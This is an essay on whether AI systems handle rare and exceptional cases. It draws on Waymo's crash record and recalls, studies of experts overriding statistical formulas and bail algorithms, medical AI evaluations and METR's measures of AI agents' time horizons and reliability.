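Demis Hassabis proposed a harder test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a model only on what people knew by 1911, then seeing whether it could come up with general relativity.

Zhang Jiaxin describes an early attempt in which an independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. The researcher gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of Einstein's thought experiment with the lift. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it could not develop the thought. It mostly failed, often imitating the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

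This failure is weak evidence about leading models, because they train on far more text than survives from before 1900. A success would also have been hard to interpret, because the researcher had already picked out the clues that mattered, the photoelectric effect and the lift. Picking them out was a large part of Einstein's achievement.

Later knowledge can also leak into the training text through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. Another team's model, meant to contain no knowledge from after 1930, sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff suggests a leak.

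*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests avoiding the problem by inventing artificial worlds with hidden laws and asking a model to discover them. If AI systems succeeded there but made no comparable advances in real physics, the remaining laws might be too complex or too hard to test for anyone to find. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a simple version of such worlds, although their players know there are rules to discover. Researchers could make the test more like Le Verrier's situation by giving a model a theory that almost works and data that differ slightly from its predictions, without telling the model that anything is wrong.

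## Driving as a test of the long tail

Driving offers a measurable test because police and regulators count car crashes, whereas nobody can count the scientific anomalies that a model failed to notice. It was also the sceptics' chief example for years, as with Koopman's overturned trailer, because roads keep producing odd situations and a wrong response can kill someone. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven far enough to test the sceptics' argument.

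### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

Alyssa Vance wrote *Humans are very reliable agents* in June 2022, when Google's self-driving project was thirteen years old and still not in wide use. Machine learning systems had made rapid progress with text and images over the same period. Vance's main explanation for the difference was that benchmarks measure average-case performance, while a driverless car has to match people's worst-case performance.

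Vance roughly estimated that this standard allows one fatal error in ten billion decisions, assuming 100 decisions per mile. For comparison, Vance cited text-generating models that the research group Redwood Research had made about 99.997% reliable. A car with that reliability would make an error about every 330 miles. Vance expected AI to match human drivers eventually, but thought each additional "nine" of reliability would take another round of engineering.

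The main objection is that drivers can correct most errors. Suppose a fatal crash requires five wrong decisions in a row, each independent of the last. A driver who gets one decision in 100 wrong would then make five such errors in a row only about once in ten billion tries, so the standard for each decision is much easier to meet. But mistakes are often not independent. A driver who has fallen asleep will get the next decision wrong too, and so will a program that has mistaken a closed lane for an open one. The objection therefore applies more to brief slips than to misunderstandings that affect several decisions in a row.

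Some commenters gave part of the credit to engineers, who have spent a century designing roads and cars around human error. One described tests in which drivers steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because they could more easily make an extreme movement by accident. These designs may give less protection to a machine that makes different mistakes.

Another commenter pointed out that the death rate includes drunk, tired and texting drivers, so an alert driver is much safer than the average. Whether that matters depends on which drivers robotaxis replace. Taxi drivers are probably sober, but cheap robotaxis might also replace some drunk drivers.

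### Waymo's record

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number expected if people had driven the same distance in the same areas. Waymo publishes the reductions, and the counts in the first three rows are calculated from them.

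| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

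These figures include crashes that somebody else caused. There were only three serious crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

At 100 decisions per mile, Waymo's cars had made about 27 billion decisions. They had one serious crash per nine billion decisions, compared with one per 470 million for human drivers. So Waymo's cars avoid crashes with serious injuries about as reliably as Vance estimated that people avoid fatal ones.

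Waymo has driven too few miles to draw strong conclusions about deaths. At the national rate of one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 2.7 deaths over this distance, and would have none about 7% of the time by luck. Even a record with no deaths would therefore be weak evidence of a lower death rate. Waymo does not report a separate comparison for deaths.

A low crash rate is better evidence about the long tail than high accuracy on a set of photographs. Most miles are uneventful for any competent driver, so crashes come mainly from unusual moments. Waymo similarly points out that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly encounter people stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights. If the cars handled such cases badly, they would crash more often.

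The comparison depends on how Waymo builds the human benchmark. Its researchers start with police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix.

People also fail to report many crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones. The researchers correct the injury benchmark using a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They make no such correction for serious injuries, so any underreporting there would make the 95% figure too low.

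Waymo does these calculations itself, but outsiders can check them. The company must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, which can investigate any gaps. Anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis, which uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the transport institute UMTRI, who says the consistency across locations supports the conclusions.

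The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

The benchmark has other limits. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the comparison does not adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo can also keep its cars off a road in bad weather, while the human figures include whatever weather people drove in. These differences could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. They don't cover freeways, where the cars have had some of their worst trouble.

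### School buses, floods and closed lanes

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. After its cars passed some stopped buses, Waymo said it had finished updating the software in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations had come after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one violation, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

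In April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but kept going, and the water swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect such a flood and slow down but not stop, so the problem was not only one of detection. NHTSA's (2026) recall notice for 3,791 vehicles lists tighter weather limits and new maps as the temporary remedy, which keeps cars away from floods but doesn't teach them what to do at one.

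Freeway construction has been a more persistent problem. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and issued a recall in June after its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones, CBS News reports in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo later resumed the rides. Its cars had eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

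On 6 November a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Starting 11 November, California banned the company from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It also issued two recalls of all 4,488 of its vehicles on the same day, one over closed lanes and one because cars did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

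The incident on Interstate 280 is very close to what the sceptics predicted. In a "traffic break", a police car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold the traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls never having heard of the practice before moving to California, but slowing down the first time anyway, because a police officer swerving with the lights on probably doesn't want to be passed. This is the kind of common sense that Brachman and Levesque think people use when routine fails. The Waymo followed something like the usual rules of the road, which were wrong for this situation.

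School buses and roadworks fit the prediction less well. They are exceptions, because they temporarily close an open road, but they are not rare. The rules for them are in every driver's handbook, and Waymo had known about both problems for months, so a shortage of examples probably does not explain why failures continued after a recall. The difficulty may be recognising all the ways a crew can close a lane, or changing one behaviour without disturbing others.

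The sceptics also do not distinguish between mishandling an exception and hurting someone. A car can fail to recognise why a lane is closed and still avoid the workers in it. Hogan thinks the traffic break would probably not have ended too badly, because Waymos are good at avoiding collisions. But a response that is safe for one car can cause problems for a city when many cars respond the same way at once. Paoletto mentions videos of Waymos stopping at intersections during a power cut, which affects every car in the area. Cars that share software can also repeat the same mistake. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymos entered the same closure on Route 101.

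It is hard to tell whether people do better in these situations, because the reports give only the number of times Waymos made mistakes. A fair comparison would also need to show how often human drivers make mistakes, and how often both Waymos and human drivers encounter closed lanes or stopped school buses.

### Hard cases that are not rare

*Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far rare cases and hard cases overlap for robots that travel on pavements. The researchers collected about 500 hours of video that people filmed while walking through 30 cities, and trained a model to predict the walker's next five positions, one second apart. They called an episode rare if it combined objects, positions and movements that seldom occur together, and hard if the model's error was among the largest.

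Only 24% of the hard episodes were rare, and only 14% of the rare episodes were hard. A rare episode was still about three times as likely to be hard as a typical one. The exact shares are a little doubtful, because they imply that about 8% of episodes were rare, while the researchers report a 5% cutoff. Either way, most hard episodes involved fairly common situations. Some recurring failures came when the walker had to stop in a dense crowd or deal with cyclists and scooters.

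Xia and colleagues then gave the model extra training on different kinds of episodes. The table shows its average distance from the path the walker actually took.

| Extra training | Error on all episodes | Error on hard episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 cm | 28.6 cm |
| Random episodes | 9.1 cm | 27.7 cm |
| Hard episodes | 12.1 cm | 23.0 cm |
| Hard and random episodes | 9.3 cm | 21.7 cm |

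Adding more ordinary data barely helped with the hard episodes. Training only on hard episodes helped much more but made the model worse overall, and mixing the two kinds of data avoided most of that decline. This supports collecting difficult cases deliberately, though a developer who looked only for rare cases would miss most of the difficult ones. The study is weaker evidence about danger, because it counts a safe path as an error if the walker took a different one.

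### How much of this is scaling

Waymo's record shows that a machine can handle much of the long tail of driving, but it doesn't show whether scaling alone would be enough. Vance noted in 2022 that self-driving systems combined several models in a larger framework, unlike GPT-3, which was a single network.

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar can detect a large object in the road even if the software cannot identify it. This helps the car follow Marcus's rule, "don't run into big things", even when it does not recognise an overturned trailer. Maps give the car information about a road before it gets there. Waymo also sets rules about where and in what weather the cars may drive, as it did in response to the flood.

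Simulation provides practice with events too rare or dangerous to wait for. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulation was, but they cover deadly cases, for which Waymo has too few real miles.

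In an uncommon situation, a car can also request information from a remote worker. Waymo says this is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. So people still interpret some of the exceptions, and the crash figures measure the cars and their remote helpers together. That is reasonable for judging safety, but it makes the figures less useful for judging what the software has learned.

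Scaling does improve the learned parts. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo paper, found that models that predict how traffic will move and plan the car's path improved as training used more computing power, including in closed-loop tests, where the car's own actions change what happens next. Closed-loop tests matter because a model can predict recorded driving well and still go wrong once its own small errors add up. The best balance was to increase model size 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate for text. But these results are averages, so they do not show that a larger model would have stayed behind the police on Interstate 280.

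Tesla's approach is closer to pure learning. It relies on cameras without lidar, and since 2024 it has used a network trained largely on recordings of its customers' driving. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise. That October, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Tesla's driving system had run red lights or entered the wrong lane.

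Tesla has published crash rates for its customers' cars, but a person was supposed to be supervising them. If the driver brakes in time, the car's mistake does not appear as a crash, so the figures cannot be compared with Waymo's. A fair comparison would need a similar number of driverless miles on similar roads. Even then, if Tesla's record were worse, the cause could be its fewer kinds of sensors rather than its greater reliance on learning.

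## Whether people handle exceptions better than statistical rules

Critics of machine learning often assume that a person would have caught the exception a model missed. Crash records provide evidence on this for human drivers. Psychologists have tested the assumption for other kinds of judgement since the 1920s by comparing people with formulas far simpler than today's models.

The best-known example in favour of human judgement comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who mostly argued for statistical prediction. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, he imagined a sociologist with a formula that predicts who will go to the cinema. It gives a professor an 84% chance of going on Friday night. Then the sociologist learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, but it would be absurd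 to still expect him to go.

Grove and Meehl (1996) argue in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that such rare facts matter because together they form a long tail that could affect a sizeable share of people.

### Why Meehl still preferred formulas

By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. The formula did at least as well in essentially all of them. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted students' first-year college grades after interviewing them and reading their test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page form. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

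Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to parole. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than the experts in 33–47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6–16%. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person. According to Grove and Meehl, experience made little or no difference to the experts' accuracy. In most of the studies the experts had all the formula's information and more, so they had a chance to notice any broken legs.

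Grove and Meehl show with simple arithmetic what this implies about overrides. Suppose the prediction is yes or no. When the expert and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. So

$$\text{expert's accuracy} - \text{formula's accuracy} = d\,(2q - 1)$$

where $d$ is the share of cases in which they disagree and $q$ is the share of those disagreements in which the expert is right. If the expert is less accurate overall, $q$ must be below one half. For example, suppose a formula is right about 700 of 1,000 parolees. A parole board overrides it 200 times and ends up right about 660. The board must have corrected 80 of the formula's mistakes and spoiled 120 of its right answers. Its members may well remember the 80 and forget the 120.

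People see too many exceptions, or "broken legs," because few facts are as decisive as a hip cast. Anyone can see the cast, and it keeps almost everyone at home. A parole board's impression that a prisoner is evasive is much less reliable, and it predicts reoffending less well than a cast predicts staying home.

The higher the probability a formula gives, the stronger the evidence needed to overrule it. An 84% chance that the professor goes out is odds of 5.25 to 1, so a new fact makes staying home the likelier outcome only if it is more than 5.25 times as common among people who stay in as among people who go out. A hip cast easily meets that threshold. If the professor merely looks tired, and looking tired is twice as common among people who stay in, his chance of going out falls only to 72%, so an observer who predicts that he will stay home will usually be wrong.

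These studies don't quite show that experts are bad at exceptions, because they too measure average accuracy. Grove and Meehl point out that many disagreements between expert and formula may have nothing to do with special circumstances. The expert may give the wrong weight to facts the formula also uses, or weigh them differently from one day to the next. Those mistakes could outnumber the expert's correct overrides, and discouraging every override might then make the expert even less accurate. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated such mistakes from correct overrides.

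### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail hearings provide better evidence, because judges make many similar predictions. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, based largely on the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. But researchers cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared an algorithm with judges in New York, where some judges release many more defendants than others. From the defendants whom lenient judges had released, the algorithm picked the riskiest to jail until its release rate matched that of a stricter judge. They estimated that the algorithm could cut misconduct, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in misconduct.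 These results are simulated, and a real court would probably gain less because judges could still overrule the algorithm.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who could override an algorithm's recommendations about whom to release. A judge might override the algorithm just to release more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin.

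The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it at least as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To find out what they did differently, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed this imitation of themselves, which suggests they were using something useful that was not in the record. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, so whatever they added was mostly noise. This comes close to the separation Grove and Meehl wanted.

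In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. That arrest was vivid but was almost no evidence about the next defendant. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

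An override therefore helps when the person knows something the algorithm does not, has observed it reliably, and has good reason to think it changes the outcome. Grove and Meehl advise experts to set a high threshold for overriding. That is sensible for most people, but the bail results suggest that the kind of reason matters more than the number of overrides. A court or hospital could also record each person's overrides and check how often they were right.

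A useful reason to override a model is also harder to find when the model reads more. Meehl's formula had no input for a broken leg, but a language model that reads the professor's medical notes will find the hip cast. People then have an advantage only when they know something nobody has written down, or when the model fails to use a fact it has.

Good predictions do not help much if people ignore them. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI tools in the courts, concludes that the tools have had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

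### Patients who do not fit the average

Medicine has its own version of the broken leg. When one label covers several kinds of patient, a model can score well overall but do poorly on one kind, such as patients with a collapsed lung but no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. They suggest three ways to look for it: doctors can label the kinds of patient before the test or search the model's mistakes for a pattern afterwards, or a program can group similar images. Labelling in advance is the most thorough method, but it only covers kinds of patient that somebody has thought of.

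Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, argue that the problem begins in training. They describe a healthy 23-year-old who took the antibiotic Bactrim for acne and developed severe lung failure. Blood cultures found no infection, and autoimmune tests did not explain it either. After talking to specialists, her doctors suspected an extremely rare reaction to the drug. The hospital's AI early-warning system never raised an alert. It had learned about lung failure mainly from patients with sepsis, pneumonia or injuries, and relied on signs such as positive cultures.

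Azhir and colleagues attribute the failure to averaging the loss over patients. Once a model does well on common cases, a rare group's influence on training can exceed its share of the patients, contrary to their claim that it never can. Under log loss, each example's influence on the model's output is proportional to its error, the gap between the predicted probability and the truth. If 999 ordinary patients each have an error of 0.001, their combined influence is at most 0.999, the same as that of one rare patient with an error of 0.999. A more likely explanation is that the system had seen few or no reactions to Bactrim, and reweighting cannot supply missing examples.

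The case is also weak evidence that doctors handle exceptions better, because doctors who miss a rare drug reaction don't usually find out and write it up. The paper reports no experiment comparing doctors with statistical rules.

Their lung cancer example is more convincing. A class of drugs works for about 10% of patients overall, but for nearly 70% of those whose tumours have a mutation in a gene called EGFR. If one patient in eight has the mutation, these patients account for almost nine of the ten percentage points, and the drugs work for fewer than 2% of everyone else, so the average is far from the rate in either group. A model that never receives the genetic test result cannot tell the two groups apart, however its developers weight the patients. With the result, it can easily learn the pattern. So the remedy is to add the missing variable, as it was with broken legs in Meehl's formula.

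Azhir and colleagues propose that hospitals report how much worse a model does on rare cases than on common ones, and whether its confidence in rare cases matches how often it is right. They would also give rare cases more weight in training, but only if performance on common cases stays above a set minimum, because a model could otherwise neglect ordinary patients to catch unusual ones. Committees of doctors, patients, economists and ethicists would choose the weights and publish their reasons, because how much one disease matters compared with another is not a technical question.

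Separate reporting is a good idea, but small numbers limit what it can reveal. If a hospital has ten patients with a condition and the model detects it in eight, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The proposal for choosing which conditions to monitor is more doubtful. It divides a condition's clinical importance by how common the condition is. If two diseases are equally serious but one is ten times rarer, the rarer one gets ten times the priority, although catching it would help a tenth as many people.

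### Difficult diagnoses

The strongest recent evidence for machines comes from Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. Microsoft tested it on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Park (2026), in the Korean news outlet iNews24, reports that it diagnosed 83% correctly. Generalist physicians got 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On a separate set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

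In most of the journal cases, the obvious diagnosis would be wrong. A system that had learned only what typical patients look like should do badly on them, but MAI-DxO did well. The physicians' scores also show how often people miss exceptions. But Park relays TechCrunch's objection that generalists would not normally handle such cases. In a hospital, specialists or a team would take over, and Microsoft did not test the system against them.

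The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, an article on an earlier version of the system, raises the question of whether the test rewards diagnosing rare diseases without recognising common ones. This matters because a collection of puzzling cases contains few patients with nothing much wrong. Suppose a disease affects one in 10,000 people who come in with headaches, and a system catches it 83% of the time but also wrongly diagnoses it in 1% of the others. Fewer than one in a hundred of its diagnoses of that disease would be correct, and the rest could lead to needless scans or operations.

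The emergency cases partly answer this objection, since they are closer to ordinary hospital work. But all the cases were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the results do not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has announced a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### A screening trial with 106,000 women

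A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening has the opposite strengths. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. In the AI group, a program scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read most of the scans while two read those with the highest scores. The trial measured people and AI working together. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

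| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms did not increase. Cancers that surface between screenings are the most important check, because they include those the radiologists missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was 11 cancers, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 between groups this size.

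Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would not have caused symptoms for years, if ever. Finding these raises the share of cancers found at screening even if it does not help the patient. Still, the trial is good evidence that AI support did not make ordinary screening much worse, and the support reduced radiologists' workload.

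The breast cancer trial cannot show much about rare cancers. A type that makes up 1% of breast cancers would account for about four cases in each group, so the AI could miss all of them without much effect on the overall result. Hidden stratification can therefore go undetected even in a large, well-run trial. Microsoft's test includes many rare conditions, but it cannot show how often they would come up or how many healthy people the system would wrongly flag as ill.

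Direct results on rare diseases are less favourable to AI than Microsoft's. Badhe and colleagues cite a study called MIMIC-RD, in which open-source models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, combines several rounds of questions and checks, so its higher score may partly reflect a better method. Published cases are also easier in one respect, because their writers already knew the diagnosis and selected the details that matter. Without a figure for doctors on the same patients, we can't tell whether people would have missed fewer.

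A randomised trial on a rare disease that affects one patient in 10,000 would need about 1.6 million people. Each of its two groups would have to include about 80 patients with the disease to distinguish a method that catches 80% of cases from one that catches 60%. It would be much cheaper to collect past records of patients with rare diseases from many hospitals, mix them with records of people who had the same symptoms but a common disease, and have specialists and the AI diagnose every case.

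## How reliable AI agents are on ordinary work

Most work is more routine than diagnosing a rare disease. Companies now give AI agents jobs such as fixing a program or changing a booking. These agents are models that use tools and take many steps on their own. They can finish much longer tasks than they could a year ago, but they are dependable only on tasks much shorter than the longest they can finish.

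### Success at 50% and at 80%

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains the best-known measure of agents' ability, the time horizon. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

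To get the human times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the formula gives $p = 1/2$. For $p$ to be 80%, $(t/h)^\beta$ has to equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

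In March 2026 the top model was Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Tasks had to be about a tenth as long for it to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time. These figures include a correction METR made that month to its fitting program, which had been making every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

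The numbers are still very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The test has few long tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, with the rest estimated. Leaving out public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Newer models have probably passed that limit.

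The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of allowing for errors in the human times, and each changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

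When task length is measured by how long people take, the same proportional increase can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

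### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised may care more about a 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and it is harder to design those and measure how long people take on them. An agent would have to succeed about 300 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. Faulty tasks would also matter more. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a marking mistake, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

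METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Its March analysis, which compared several ways of fitting the curve, provides some support for this. The version that gave every model the same slope, $\beta$, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. With a common slope, all the horizons grow at the same rate, and those for higher reliability reach any given length later.

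On that version of the curve, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon and 240 times its 99% horizon. If horizons double every 131 days, the best agents' 80% horizon reaches a given length about ten months after their 50% horizon does, and their 99% horizon reaches it nearly three years after. This would support the defenders of scaling, because the same progress that lets agents complete a task half the time would later make them dependable at it.

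But the curve is least reliable at very high success rates. For Opus 4.6, the common-slope version implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while the standard version implies about 20 seconds. The standard curve fits badly because models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. To allow for those failures, it has to fall gradually, which also raises the success rates it predicts on long tasks. A model can therefore appear able to do longer tasks partly because it fails some short ones. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

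METR mentions research suggesting that people get between 0.5% and 1% of trivial tasks wrong. A 99% standard is therefore roughly what one might expect from a person doing simple work without checks.

### What a 50% success rate means

An agent with a 50% success rate may fail at random or always fail the same tasks. METR found a mix of the two for an agent using GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which it succeeds half the time) was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

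The difference matters when someone retries a task. The table is based on the assumptions that the agent has an even chance of success on each attempt at a task with mixed results, and that attempts are independent.

| | Even chance on every task | GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds at least once in five attempts | 97% | 66% |
| Succeeds on all five attempts | 3% | 34% |

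GPT-5's pattern is better for a user who needs the same task done repeatedly, because the agent is fully dependable on a third of the tasks. It is worse for a user who hopes retrying will eventually work. Both users need to know which tasks the agent completes reliably and which it doesn't, and a success rate of 50% doesn't identify them.

### The same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues measured this kind of dependability by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They ran every task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, using files and reasoning through several steps. The airline section of τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its original 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

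They used twelve measures, which fall into four groups:

| Group | What they tested |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs gave the same result, took similar steps and cost similar amounts |
| Robustness | Whether the agent coped with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matched how often it was right, and was higher when it succeeded |
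| Safety | How often it broke rules, and how much harm that could do |

In the robustness tests, tools failed a fifth of the time, and the agent also received each instruction in five other wordings. In the predictability test, the agent rated its confidence after it finished.

Over 24 months of model releases, agents' accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability, a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, yet many did worse when a request was reworded, even though a customer who asks to "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who asks to cancel a subscription.

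The newest models did break fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Their confidence also came closer to their actual success rates, but confidence can be right on average without showing which tasks a model will fail. If a model reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Recent models had generally become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse.

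The study has several limits. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, each one counts for almost four percentage points, and a model whose true success rate is 80% could score from 65% to 95%. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark, and a better one might have made the agents more consistent. They used a language model to judge whether agents had broken rules, so some of those judgements may be wrong. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a problem in more ways, and reaching the right answer in a different way is not always a fault.

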